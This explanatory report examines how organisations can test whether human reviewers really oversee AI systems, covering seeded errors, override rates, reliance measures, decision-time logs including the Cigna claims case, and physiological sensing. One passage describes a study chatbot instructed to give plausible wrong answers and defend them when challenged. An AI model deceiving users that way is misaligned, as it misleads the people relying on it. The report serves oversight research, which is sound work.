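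Collecting the same evidence from ordinary work takes far longer. If real errors occur once in 1,000 decisions, about 60,000 decisions will contain 60 errors. A reviewer handling 200 decisions a day would need 300 working days to get through them, and by then both the reviewer and the AI system might have changed. If one decision in 50 contained a seeded error, the same reviewer would meet 60 of them in 15 days. The examiner would also know where the seeded errors were, whereas nobody may ever find the errors a reviewer misses in ordinary work.

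The bound applies only to errors like the ones in the test. Suppose that 57 of the 60 seeded errors are routine and three are dangerous, and the reviewer catches them all. The 3/*n* shortcut is too inaccurate for only three errors, but by the exact formula, the reviewer could still be missing up to 63% of dangerous errors. If the reviewer is there to catch dangerous errors, most of the 60 seeded errors should be dangerous.

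### When the test differs from the work

Planting errors makes errors more common, and people find common things more easily than rare ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with volunteers who searched cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find a target seem to become more willing to decide that there isn't one.

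A test with many planted errors could therefore make reviewers look several times better than they are in ordinary work. About a quarter of the judgements in *EduPanel* concerned planted errors, a far higher share than a good AI system would produce. If rarity affects experts who check AI ratings as it affected Wolfe's volunteers, they would catch fewer than 44% of errors in everyday work. The size of the effect may differ, though, because searching a picture for a hammer is quite different from judging a rating.

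*Bias in the Loop* found little sign that test errors also make reviewers more watchful for a while. Whether the AI's first three tables were right or wrong made no clear difference to how people handled the next seven. This seems to conflict with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which says that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. However, the experiment was short, and its participants had not already seen months of flawless output.

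The simplest remedy is to keep planting errors permanently. Working conditions then match the test conditions, and reviewers benefit from seeing errors more often, which is one reason airports use threat image projection. One planted error in every 50 decisions takes about 2% of reviewers' time. The scores are valid only while the planting continues, so an organisation that stops it to save money can't rely on the old ones.

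An organisation that wants to know how reviewers perform without that help can plant errors as rarely as real ones occur and pool the results. If one decision in 1,000 contained a planted error, a hundred reviewers making 600 decisions each would meet about 60 between them. This would measure only the group's average performance. Most reviewers would meet one planted error or none, so the organisation could not tell which of them had stopped paying attention.

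Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeds. Some projected threats look artificial. This could undermine the method, according to *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (2025), which tested security officers with images from an international airport. If a screener catches the fifth of the seeds that are obviously artificial and 70% of the rest, the screener will score 76% rather than 70%. To check for this, an examiner could ask experienced staff to sort seeds from real errors, then discard the seeds they identify. This takes up the staff's time, and the examiner can no longer test them with the seeds they have seen.

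Seeds can also be convincing yet differ from real failures. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had AI systems look for them. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may well have the same difficulty, since an omission leaves nothing on the page to look wrong. An examiner who plants only inserted mistakes would not learn whether reviewers miss omissions. Taking seeds from records of real failures makes them more realistic, but those records contain only the failures that somebody eventually caught.

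A seeded error must also do no harm if the reviewer misses it. This is easy at an airport, because the bag never contained a bomb. If an examiner plants a wrong payment in an AI agent's work, something has to block the payment after the reviewer approves it, and the reviewer must not be able to see the block beforehand. Building that safeguard could take more work than writing the seeded errors.

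Finally, even the 10% false alarm rate in *EduPanel* would be a burden where errors are rare. If a reviewer with the same false alarm and detection rates checked 1,000 outputs, one of them wrong, they would object to about 100 correct outputs and have less than a 50% chance of catching the error.

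## What records of decisions reveal

Planting errors takes effort and uses up some of the reviewers' time. Many review systems keep a log anyway, and an analyst can study it without interrupting anyone. Depending on the system, the log may show:

- the override rate, which is the share of the AI's outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes
- the time each decision took
- which evidence the reviewer opened before deciding
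- whether the reviewer asked the AI for an explanation
- whether the reviewer changed their own answer after seeing the AI's.

These indicators concern attention, judgement and time, which are preconditions of meaningful human control. Each indicator is easy to misread. A reviewer can open every file without reading any of them. Someone who asks for an explanation may doubt the output, or may have already accepted it and want text for the record.

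### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Reviewers override outputs that are wrong, and sometimes outputs that are right, so the override rate has two parts:

override rate = (AI error rate × share of errors caught) + (share of outputs that are correct × share of those wrongly overridden)

Suppose an AI system is wrong in 2% of cases and every reviewer wrongly overrides 1% of its correct outputs. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of errors overrides 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 2.8% of cases. A careless reviewer who catches 10% of errors overrides about 1.2%. The careless reviewer lets through nine times as many errors but overrides only 16 fewer cases in 1,000.

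A manager who knows that careful reviewers override 2.8% of cases might want to test whether a particular reviewer falls short. The usual formula for a one-sample test of a proportion is:

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the careful rate (0.0278) and p₁ the careless rate (0.0118). The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the careless reviewer. The answer is about 670 decisions, in which the careful reviewer would override about 19 outputs and the careless one about 8. A manager who has no benchmark and can only compare two reviewers needs nearly 1,200 decisions from each.

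At 200 decisions a day, reaching 670 takes more than three days. The override rate might therefore reveal a careless habit, but it can't show that a reviewer stopped paying attention a few hours ago.

The calculation also assumes that decisions are independent and that the manager knows both the AI's error rate and how often reviewers override correct outputs. If the manager is wrong about either rate, analyzing more decisions won't correct the result.

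| Reviewer | AI error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Override rate | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2% | 90% | 1% | 2.8% | 65% |
| Careless | 2% | 10% | 1% | 1.2% | 17% |
| Careless, overrides more | 2% | 10% | 2.7% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Careful, with a better AI | 0.2% | 90% | 1% | 1.2% | 15% |

A careless reviewer who rejects more correct outputs can have the same override rate as a careful one. A careful reviewer's override rate also falls when the AI improves, which can make them look careless. Having a colleague check the overrides would expose the reviewer who rejects too many correct outputs, since only 7% of that reviewer's overrides are right. It would not distinguish a careless reviewer who rejects fewer outputs from a careful one with a better AI, because their overrides are right about equally often.

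Rechecking the outputs that reviewers *accepted* works better. In 200 accepted outputs, an auditor would expect to find fewer than one error from either careful reviewer and between three and four from either careless one. Finding so few errors takes a lot of work, so examiners plant errors instead.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. Researchers have often measured both by counting how often people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that someone who agrees with the AI might have reached the same answer without it. A doctor who would have missed a tumour without the AI has made a different mistake from one who abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the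 AI's advice.

They therefore record each person's answer before and after the advice, and count only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first. This gives two measures:

- relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer
- relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

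Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance. Someone who always ignores it gets the opposite scores, so neither measure means much without the other.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to each judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, choosing the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict switched to it in 29.6% of the cases where it disagreed with them and was right (relative AI reliance). They kept their own answer in 71.9% of the cases where it disagreed and was wrong (relative self-reliance). The researchers take the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. That seems too generous, because participants also kept their own answer in 70.4% of the cases where the AI was right, so they were mostly sticking to their first answer regardless. Their accuracy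 was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it, when guessing would have scored about 50%.

Another group also saw which words had influenced the AI. Their relative AI reliance was higher, at 38.9%, while their self-reliance was about the same, at 69.5%. They had at least some ability to tell good advice from bad, although the difference in AI reliance was only just statistically significant.

Ordinary logs rarely contain the data these measures need. The workflow has to ask reviewers for an answer before they see the AI's, and somebody has to establish the correct answer afterwards. Even without the correct answer, an analyst can use reviewers' first answers to calculate how far they move towards the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, *Measuring and mitigating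 overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the weight of advice. If a claims handler estimates a repair at $1,000, the AI suggests $2,000 and the handler settles on $1,600, the handler has moved 60% of the way and the weight of advice is 0.6. Judging whether the handler was right to move that far requires the actual cost of the repair.

Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, proposes a broader set of measures for deciding whether people are ready to work with an AI system. They fall into four groups: the quality of the final decisions, how people used the advice, what harm resulted, and whether people improved with practice. Lee gives formulas for calculating most of them from logs. The most useful here is the reliance slope:

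reliance slope = share of correct outputs accepted − share of incorrect outputs accepted

The careful reviewers in the table accept 99% of correct outputs and 10% of incorrect ones, so their slope is 89 percentage points, whichever AI they work with. The careless reviewers have slopes of 9 and about 7 points. The slope therefore distinguishes careful from careless reviewers where the override rate does not, but calculating it requires knowing which of the accepted outputs were wrong.

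Lee acknowledges that right answers may arrive late or cost too much to establish, and suggests checking a sample or using proxies such as how often reviewers disagree with the AI or escalate cases. These proxies are ambiguous in the same way as the override rate. One of Lee's measures avoids the problem by counting how often reviewers break a rule about their own conduct. For example, if policy requires a second opinion on every payment above $10,000, an analyst can count the payments that went out without one, even if nobody knows which payments were mistakes.

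The proposal's measure of AI-caused harm has the same formula as its measure of people changing a right answer to a wrong one, although it puts them in different groups. The formula doesn't check whether the AI's advice was wrong, so changes that people made against that advice may count as harm caused by the AI. Lee sets no score at which a person counts as ready, and calls the set of measures a starting point that needs validation in each field. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, also finds limited research on whether the measures of reliance are valid across different domains.

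### Decision time and the Cigna case

A log of decision times can show that a review did not happen, even if nobody knows which decisions were correct. In 2023, for example, the news organisation ProPublica reported with The Capitol Forum that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of the previous year, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

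The insurer Cigna used software called PxDx to check whether the diagnosis on each bill was on a list of those that justified the treatment. If it was not, the claim went to one of the company's doctors for rejection. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

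ProPublica took the 1.2-second figure from Cigna's internal documents. According to the same documents, one doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if that doctor had spent 40 eight-hour days on nothing else, each claim would have received less than ten seconds on average.

Before publication, Cigna told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) later said that PxDx uses neither AI nor an algorithm, covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and runs only after treatment. In a longer reply, Cigna said that it automatically pays 94% of the claims in this process, that its medical directors review those where the codes don't match, and that they have no incentive to deny claims. Becker's reported that Cigna reviews the mismatched claims individually and sends its doctors no more than 50 at a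 time (*Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*).

In a follow-up article, ProPublica listed four objections that Cigna had sent after the first one appeared. None of them disputed the 1.2 seconds.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge let part of the case continue, but according to Courthouse News, such a ruling does not decide who is right. The court scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

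If the times are accurate, the doctors cannot have read the patients' records and controlled the rejections in name only, even if the software's list was medically sound and nearly every rejection correct. If matching two codes doesn't require a doctor's judgement, as Cigna may believe, the doctor's signature adds nothing. A doctor's review matters when the list is wrong about a patient. One patient whom ProPublica interviewed had a $350 vitamin D test rejected as medically unnecessary, although the test had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection, partly because the patient had no earlier record of the deficiency. An outside doctor read the file and overturned the rejection.

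To use decision times more widely, an organisation needs a minimum time below which nobody could have done the review. It could time competent reviewers on cases that require them to read the evidence, and treat any decision faster than their fastest as unreviewed. Simple cases need a lower minimum than difficult ones. The organisation should then count the decisions below the minimum instead of averaging decision times, because an average can hide them. For example, a reviewer who approves nine cases in two seconds each and spends almost ten minutes on the tenth averages a minute per case.

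Decision times above the floor are much weaker evidence. A reviewer may open a case, answer an email and approve the case five minutes later. Slow decisions may also come from difficult cases or a slow computer. Even a reviewer who spends the time thinking may accept a wrong answer. In an experiment reported in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), some participants sat idle for a long time, began to type a question to the AI, deleted some of it, and then trusted the AI's wrong answer. This pattern came from only nine people in one task, but it shows why a minimum reviewing time would be a weak safeguard.

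### Inferring over-reliance from behaviour

Liu and colleagues recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and idle time to see whether they could detect over-reliance on a chatbot from these records. Their 77 participants used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give plausible but wrong information and to defend it if challenged. For the article and the trip, they measured over-reliance by how many planted errors remained in each participant's work. For the ranking, they compared participants' scores with and without the chatbot.

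The researchers then cut the recordings into segments of 10 to 60 seconds and used a computer to group similar ones. This produced 154 clusters, of which 54 passed their checks and 18 had a clear link to high or low over-reliance. When planning the trip, people who relied heavily on the chatbot copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. They also tended to read the task carefully before starting.

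Liu and colleagues present these correlations as a first step towards detecting over-reliance as it happens. They kept a cluster only if its average over-reliance in one part of the data predicted its average in another part. This is a sensible way to discard flukes, but because they used both parts to choose the clusters, measuring the accuracy of the remaining patterns would require testing them on new people.

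In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) trained a classifier to sort writing and programming sessions into three groups: little or no AI use, ordinary collaboration with AI, and wholesale delegation, in which a person pastes in the AI's work and barely edits it. The classifier used only the timing and size of changes. On sessions left out of its training, it correctly sorted 91.8% of writing sessions and 79.4% of programming sessions. Always guessing the most common group would have been right for 68% and 41%, respectively.

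The classifier identified delegation almost perfectly, and mistook only one of 1,447 real writing sessions and one of 219 real programming sessions for it. However, no public data on delegation existed, so Davalos and Zhang simulated it with a program that pasted in 90–98% of a document and then changed a few characters. They acknowledge that part of the success comes from how they defined the behaviour. The classifier was much worse at telling ordinary collaboration from work with little or no AI, a comparison that used only real people.

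Over-reliance can look like ordinary collaboration. The writers in these data accepted short suggestions one at a time, and about 93% of the AI's characters remained in their final texts. They may have judged and liked each suggestion or stopped judging them, and the timing looks the same in both cases. Programmers kept only 14% of accepted code suggestions intact, perhaps because faulty code fails when they run it, a check that reviewers of text don't have.

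Neither study measured whether anyone could have stopped a harmful action. Liu and colleagues come closer because their participants had errors to find. Davalos and Zhang detect a way of working that may or may not let errors through. Other projects study different preconditions for control. *TraceMind* (2026) bears on understanding, since it uses interaction traces to model which information people take in from text they write with an AI. *TutorTrace* (2026) looks for signs that programming students have become passive or are about to ask an AI tutor for help they should not need.

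### When reviewers know they are scored

Reviewers who learn that their employer flags quick approvals can wait before they click. If the employer also counts opened files, they can open them all, and if a low override rate looks bad, they can override at random. The careless reviewer in the table could raise their override rate from 1.2% to 2.8% by rejecting about one in every 60 outputs they would otherwise have accepted. This would improve the employer's figures but make the reviewing worse, because the reviewer would catch 11% of errors instead of 10% while rejecting 2.6% of correct outputs instead of 1%.

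This prediction is based on incentives, and it is unclear how many reviewers would act this way. Davalos and Zhang tested something similar by having their simulated writers paste the AI's work in chunks. The classifier still caught 82.5% of them, but it would miss anyone who retyped the text at a natural pace. Retyping an essay is tedious, whereas a reviewer who wants to look thorough only has to wait and can do something else in the meantime.

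Scores can also discourage careful review. Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, according to ProPublica. A doctor who took time to read the files would have looked slow on it.

An analyst can look for signs of gaming, such as decision times that cluster just above the limit, or overrides that are as common on correct outputs as on incorrect ones. The reliance slope is harder to fake than the override rate, because the obvious way to raise the slope is to find errors. But the slope takes more work to calculate, so employers may be tempted to score people on whatever the log already contains.

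Keeping the measures secret might delay attempts to game them, but it would mean monitoring people without their knowledge. Davalos and Zhang, writing about students, argue that institutions should say in advance what they record, and should use a flag to start a conversation, never to settle an accusation. An employer could apply the same rule to reviewers by using a suspicious log only to choose whose accepted outputs to recheck. Reviewers would then gain little by waiting before they click, because the recheck would still find the errors they had let through.

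## Reading attention and workload from the eyes, heart and brain

Researchers use sensors on or near the body to estimate attention, fatigue and mental workload, which is how much of a person's mental capacity a task takes up. These sensors keep recording when a supervisor has nothing to decide, which may be for hours, while a log of decisions would stay empty. They can also detect strain before performance drops, because people often compensate for a while by trying harder. Attention, fatigue and workload all affect whether an operator would notice a problem and think clearly about it, but they are not the same as meaningful human control.

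### The eyes

An eye tracker uses a camera to follow the pupils and work out where on a screen a person is looking. Software then calculates how long the gaze rests on each spot, how far it moves around and how often the person blinks. The tracker takes readings many times a second, so it can quickly show that a supervisor hasn't looked at an AI agent's payment log for two minutes. If faults appear only in that log, the supervisor will have missed any that occurred in that time. Looking at the log is much weaker evidence that the supervisor noticed a fault, because people can look straight at something without taking it in, as some drivers have done before a collision.

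Pupil size is a better indicator of effort. Pupils widen within a second or so when a task gets harder, but only by a fraction of a millimetre. Light has a much larger effect, so a bright window opening on the screen can shrink the pupils and look like a drop in effort. *Physiological Monitoring Under Varied Conditions of Workload and Fatigue* (Kelley, Vogl and colleagues, 2026), a US Army study, cites earlier findings that pupils shrink when people are tired and widen under a high workload. An operator who is both exhausted and overloaded might therefore have pupils of ordinary size.

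Most earlier studies had examined fatigue and workload separately. Kelley and colleagues studied them together, using sleep deprivation and tasks that ranged from simple laboratory exercises to simulated flight. Several measures responded to fatigue, especially pupil diameter. Other eye measures are less dependable. According to the report, previous studies had found that heavy workload sometimes increased eye fixations and sometimes decreased them.

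### The heart

A chest strap or watch can record each heartbeat. Heart rate variability measures how much the intervals between beats differ. It tends to fall when people concentrate hard, so researchers use it as a sign of workload.

Heart rate variability has to be measured over many beats. Researchers conventionally use five minutes of data, though they sometimes use only one. The measure might show that a shift has become too demanding, but it would be too slow to show that the supervisor was about to miss the misdirected payment in the earlier example, because the bank released the money after 60 seconds.

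Heart rate changes within seconds, but often for reasons unrelated to the task, such as standing up, talking, worrying or drinking coffee. Breathing also affects heart rate variability. A harder task may not affect either measure. In one experiment, about 20 people analysed easy and difficult video clips. They performed worse on the difficult clips and their eye movements differed, but neither their heart rate nor its variability changed significantly.

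### The brain

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks changes within milliseconds, but a usable estimate of workload or alertness generally requires several seconds of data. Blinks, a clenched jaw or a loose electrode can produce larger signals than the brain does. People also move more when they are busy than when they are bored, so this interference can increase with workload.

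Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the forehead or scalp and measures how much of it the blood absorbs. Active brain tissue receives more oxygen-rich blood, which changes the absorption, and researchers treat a rise in oxygen-rich blood at the front of the brain as a sign of mental effort. The light reaches only the outer layers of the brain. Blood flow takes about five seconds to respond fully, so fNIRS lags behind EEG. Electrical noise from muscles affects fNIRS less than EEG, but hair, sunlight, a shifting headband and blood flow in the skin can disturb it.

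### The engagement ratio

One EEG index goes back to an experiment at NASA in which brain signals switched automation on and off. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, compared several candidate indices and found that this one reflected engagement best:

engagement = beta power ÷ (alpha power + theta power)

Power is the strength of the brain's electrical activity within a band of frequencies. Theta covers roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second, alpha 8 to 13, and beta the frequencies above that. Alpha and theta power tend to rise as people relax or grow drowsy, and beta power tends to rise when they are alert. If an operator's beta power is 12, alpha 10 and theta 14, in the same units, the index is 12 ÷ (10 + 14), or 0.5. If beta then falls to 10 and alpha rises to 16, the index drops to 10 ÷ (16 + 14), or 0.33.

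The participants worked on tasks that the computer could switch between manual and automated control. Under negative feedback, the computer gave them more manual work when the index fell and less when it rose. If the index reflects engagement, and manual work raises engagement, this should keep the person near a middle level. Under positive feedback, the computer did the reverse, automating the work of people who were already disengaged, which should disengage them further. Pope and colleagues judged each index by how clearly it produced stable behaviour under negative feedback and unstable behaviour under positive feedback.

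This is a clever way to choose an index, but it doesn't prove that the chosen index measures engagement. Any signal that rises when people take manual control would pass the same test. For instance, steering with a joystick tenses muscles, and muscle activity overlaps with the beta band. The index can also mislead when people are thinking hard, because theta over the front of the brain often increases with mental effort.

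A later experiment with this kind of system addressed another doubt, that any change of pace might help people. Some participants' own EEG controlled the switching, while others went through the same sequence of switches, generated by someone else's EEG. The first group performed better and reported less workload, so the timing of the switches seems to have mattered. The experiment measured performance on a steering task and did not test whether people caught the automation's mistakes.

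### From recording to estimate

Modern systems usually combine many measurements in a classifier, a model that learns to sort recordings into states such as low and high workload. Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell, who worked for the US Air Force, built an influential one in 2003. It had to identify in real time whether each of seven people was resting, doing an easy set of simulated cockpit tasks or doing a harder version of the same set.

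The process has six steps:

1. Sensors record the signals. Wilson and Russell used six channels of EEG along with measures of the eyes, heart and breathing.
2. Software cleans the recordings, for example by removing the electrical traces of blinks from the EEG.
3. It reduces each short stretch of data to a list of numbers, called features. Wilson and Russell used 43, such as the power in each EEG band.
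4. Researchers label each stretch with the state they believe the person was in. Here the label came from the difficulty of the task.
5. The model learns which combinations of features go with which label. Wilson and Russell trained a small neural network for each person.
6. The trained model receives new data and puts out an estimate.

The network correctly identified rest 85% of the time, the easy task 82% and the hard task 86%. Random guessing among three equally common states would be right a third of the time.

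The labels are probably the weakest part of this approach. Wilson and Russell's network learned to recognise how hard the task was, which can differ from how hard the person found it. A skilled operator may be comfortable with a task that overwhelms a novice. *Synheart Capacity* (2026), which estimates mental capacity from wearable sensors, shows the effect of unclear labels. Its data came from office workers in three working conditions, and in the one that involved interruptions, it was unclear how much effort people were making. Leaving that condition out of the training for effort improved classification by 7.3%, even with fewer training examples.

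A detector of lost control would need a different kind of label, such as whether the operator caught a planted error in the next minute. These are scarce, since an operator given one planted error every half hour would produce only 16 labels in an eight-hour day.

### Giving help when the classifier asks for it

In 2007, Wilson and Russell connected a classifier to the system that people were operating. Their participants supervised several simulated military drones, examining images and choosing targets as the drones flew on. When the classifier detected high workload, the system gave the operator more time.

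This help improved performance compared with no help, and it worked significantly better than help given at random moments, so the operators did not benefit merely from having an easier task for part of the session. The gains were larger when the researchers set the difficulty that counted as high workload for each person individually rather than from a group average.

The result is encouraging for preserving control, because the system gave people time they had lacked. But workload in the experiment came from the task itself, and the computer already had information about how difficult the task was. It might have done about as well without electrodes, by counting the decisions waiting for the operator. Sensors would have to be shown to help where the computer can't otherwise detect the load, for example when an operator has slept badly or is dealing with a crisis on the phone.

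Operators can also switch on the automation themselves. In a later drone simulation, those who did so performed slightly better in their first session than those whose physiological signals activated it. The physiological group improved over the next two sessions, which suggests that people need practice with a machine that responds to their bodies. The weakness of manual activation here is that operators who have lost track without noticing won't ask for help.

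### Signs of a wandering mind

Too little work can be as harmful as too much. In 2021, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian asked 18 people to supervise an automated drone as it avoided obstacles, respond to occasional beeps, and report from time to time what they had been thinking about. When their thoughts had drifted from the task, alpha activity towards the back of the head was stronger and the brain's early response to the beeps was weaker, which suggests that the brain was processing less information from outside.

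The same signs did not appear when people's thoughts had strayed but were still related to the task. A supervisor brooding over the previous obstacle might therefore look attentive on the EEG as the drone approaches the next one. The study's labels also came from the participants' own reports, and people sometimes don't notice that their minds have wandered.

Eye movements can also reveal when a reader's attention has drifted. Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler (2010) had four people read all of *Sense and Sensibility* while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. When readers later turned out to have drifted off, they had been looking at each word for longer and slowing down less than usual for long or rare words.

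That connection might be worth measuring in people who review AI output. A reviewer whose eyes move over a routine sentence and an alarming one at the same speed is probably not reading either. However, four readers of a novel are a small sample for judging thousands of office workers. An expert may also have good reason to skim.

All these studies measured attention, but none tested whether people could have taken over from the automation, which is what matters when an operator is out of the loop.

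### Testing on people the model has not seen

Wilson and Russell trained each network on the person it would later monitor. A commercial product would ideally work on a new employee from the first day, which is much harder.

*ProtoGIB-Workload* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model trained on EEG may learn to recognise the person instead of the workload. A common way to analyse EEG is to map which parts of the brain are active together. These maps differ so much between people that two maps from the same person doing different tasks are often more alike than maps from two people doing the same task. If Anna's training data come mostly from hard tasks, the model can score well by labelling any map that looks like hers as high workload.

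The way researchers divide their data can hide this. They typically cut a recording into short windows, train the model on some and test it on the rest. *Single-Channel EEG-Based Cognitive Load Assessment in Online Learning* (2026) acknowledges that its results are optimistic because windows from the same person can end up in both the training and test sets. The stricter method trains the model on everyone except one person, tests it on that person, and repeats this for each person.

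When tested on people whose data it had been trained on, Zhang and colleagues' model classified workload correctly 96% of the time on one public dataset, 87.5% on another and 82% on data from air traffic controllers. To help it work on new people, they trained it to discard redundant connections between brain regions, keep those relevant to the task, and pull each person's map of connections for a given workload towards a shared pattern. This raised a standard classification score on new people by an average of 5.15% over the best rival methods. They don't claim to have removed all individual differences from the maps.

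Other recent results for unseen people are lower. *Synheart Capacity* reported an average score of 0.711 across 21 people, where 1 would be perfect. The spread matters at least as much as the average. The standard deviation was 0.135, so about one person in six would score below 0.58 if scores followed a bell curve. Neither they nor their employer would know this without individual testing.

*Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) estimated workload from the face and head movements of 72 people. Movement reflected workload clearly within each person, but the relationship did not transfer reliably from one person to another. A model based on one set of movement features reached 41.6% accuracy, averaged over the levels of workload, on people it had not been trained on. Adding measures of task performance raised this to 52.9%, the study's highest accuracy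 on new people. Task performance transferred better than movement did, which favours the logs and tests that employers can collect without a camera.

*Temporal Context and Architecture* (2026) classified EEG recordings but did not measure workload. Its accuracy on new people averaged 55.9% and ranged from 21% to 100%. The studies differ in their signals, the number of states they distinguish and their scoring, so the gap between 82–96% and 42–71% does not measure how much accuracy falls with a new person. Still, a vendor who quotes a figure above 90% should be able to say whose data the model was trained on.

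The usual remedy is to calibrate the system for each new operator by recording them at rest and at work, then comparing later readings with that baseline. This helps but takes time, and it may need repeating because electrode placement varies between sessions and people change from day to day. Even a leave-one-out test is easier than real use, because the unseen person still does the same task in the same laboratory with the same equipment.

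### When operators move around

Movement disturbs nearly every sensor described so far. Hollands, Albentosa and colleagues reviewed measures of cognitive load (mental workload) for NATO's research group HFM-319 to find which would work for soldiers on foot (*Measuring the Cognitive Load on the Soldier*, March 2025). They found that most were usable indoors with low to moderate movement, and many were also feasible and effective in other settings where soldiers moved little. Large exercises with a lot of movement posed serious problems, and there was little research on measuring load in such conditions.

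These findings are fairly encouraging for monitoring people who supervise AI systems, since most of them sit at a desk. Hollands and colleagues recommend combining physiological measures with questionnaires and performance measures, but warn that these will sometimes disagree. An operator may report feeling fine while their pupils and reaction times suggest otherwise, so someone has to decide in advance which measures to trust.

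A simple reaction test can complement the sensors. The Government of Canada's *Future soldier technologies* (2020) describes a field trial in which soldiers found their way around an imaginary minefield with either a digital navigation device or a map and compass. Each soldier wore a heart-rate strap and a wrist device that vibrated every 18 to 30 seconds, and had three to five seconds to respond by pressing a button. Slower or missed responses indicate that navigation is taking up more of the soldier's attention. The test measures spare attention more directly than heart rate does, but responding to each vibration also takes some of that attention.

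### Alert but mistaken

Kelley and colleagues distinguish detecting a state, such as fatigue, from predicting that performance will get worse. A tired pilot can still fly well. For human control, the more important case is an operator who is wide awake and moderately busy but completely wrong about what the system is doing.

Suppose the supervisor of the payment agent wrongly believes that the agent checks every account number against the invoice. She watches the log attentively, and her pupils and pulse are normal, but she approves a payment to the wrong account because she assumes the number has been checked. She might notice 90% of problems, judge only 20% of those rightly, and correct 95% of the ones she judges rightly. By the earlier formula, her chance of correcting a given problem would be 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.95, or about 0.17. The operator in the original example, who judged 80% rightly,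 had a chance of 0.68. Sensors that measured attention and workload perfectly could give the same readings for both people.

Sensors can show that an operator has lost control, for example by falling asleep, but they can't confirm that an operator has it. A display that showed a green "in control" light whenever the operator was alert would be worse than no display, because it would reassure people who might otherwise have checked.

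### Privacy and surveillance at work

A heart monitor used to detect fatigue can also reveal an irregular heartbeat, and EEG can show signs of epilepsy. Removing names from brain recordings may not make them anonymous, because the patterns that Zhang and colleagues try to suppress are distinctive enough to identify individuals. Employees may reasonably fear that data collected for safety will later influence promotions or dismissals, and this fear could raise their stress readings.

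Poor accuracy on new people can also be unfair. If a model works for most of a team but misreads one member in six, perhaps because of medication, disability or an unusual pupil, the same colleague may be sent home as "fatigued" week after week.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not count physical states such as fatigue as emotions, and gives systems that detect fatigue in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents as an example. It is less clear whether boredom and frustration count as emotions, and both may affect an operator's attention. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology that warns against using it to monitor employees' productivity and calls for explicit consent and transparency. The recommendation is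 not binding, and consent means little if employees could lose their jobs for refusing.

Technical limits on the data may protect people better than promises about its use. A device can process the signals itself, delete the raw recordings and pass on only a brief estimate, such as "possible fatigue". The operator can see it first and respond, perhaps by taking a break. But an estimate that never leaves the device can't help if the operator is asleep, so in dangerous work the device will sometimes need to send it to a colleague or to the machine being operated. The employer could restrict who receives it, keep it out of personnel files and agree the rules with staff beforehand.

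The employer should also have to show that no less intrusive method would work. For example, planting an error in the work tests whether a reviewer notices faults, and it records nothing about the reviewer's heart or brain. A sensor can warn in time that a pilot might fall asleep, whereas a planted error would reveal the problem too late. A headset is much harder to justify for someone who checks invoices.

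## Detecting loss of control in a team

A team can lose control even when every member passes the tests described so far. One person may see the problem and another may have the authority to stop it, but if the first never tells the second, nobody will correct it in time. Testing or monitoring each member separately won't reveal this.

Adding a second reviewer can mean fewer errors are caught if each expects the other to be watching. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 80% of an AI system's errors. Two equally careful reviewers who miss errors independently would together catch 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. If each relaxes and catches only 50%, the pair catches 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%, which is less than one careful reviewer.

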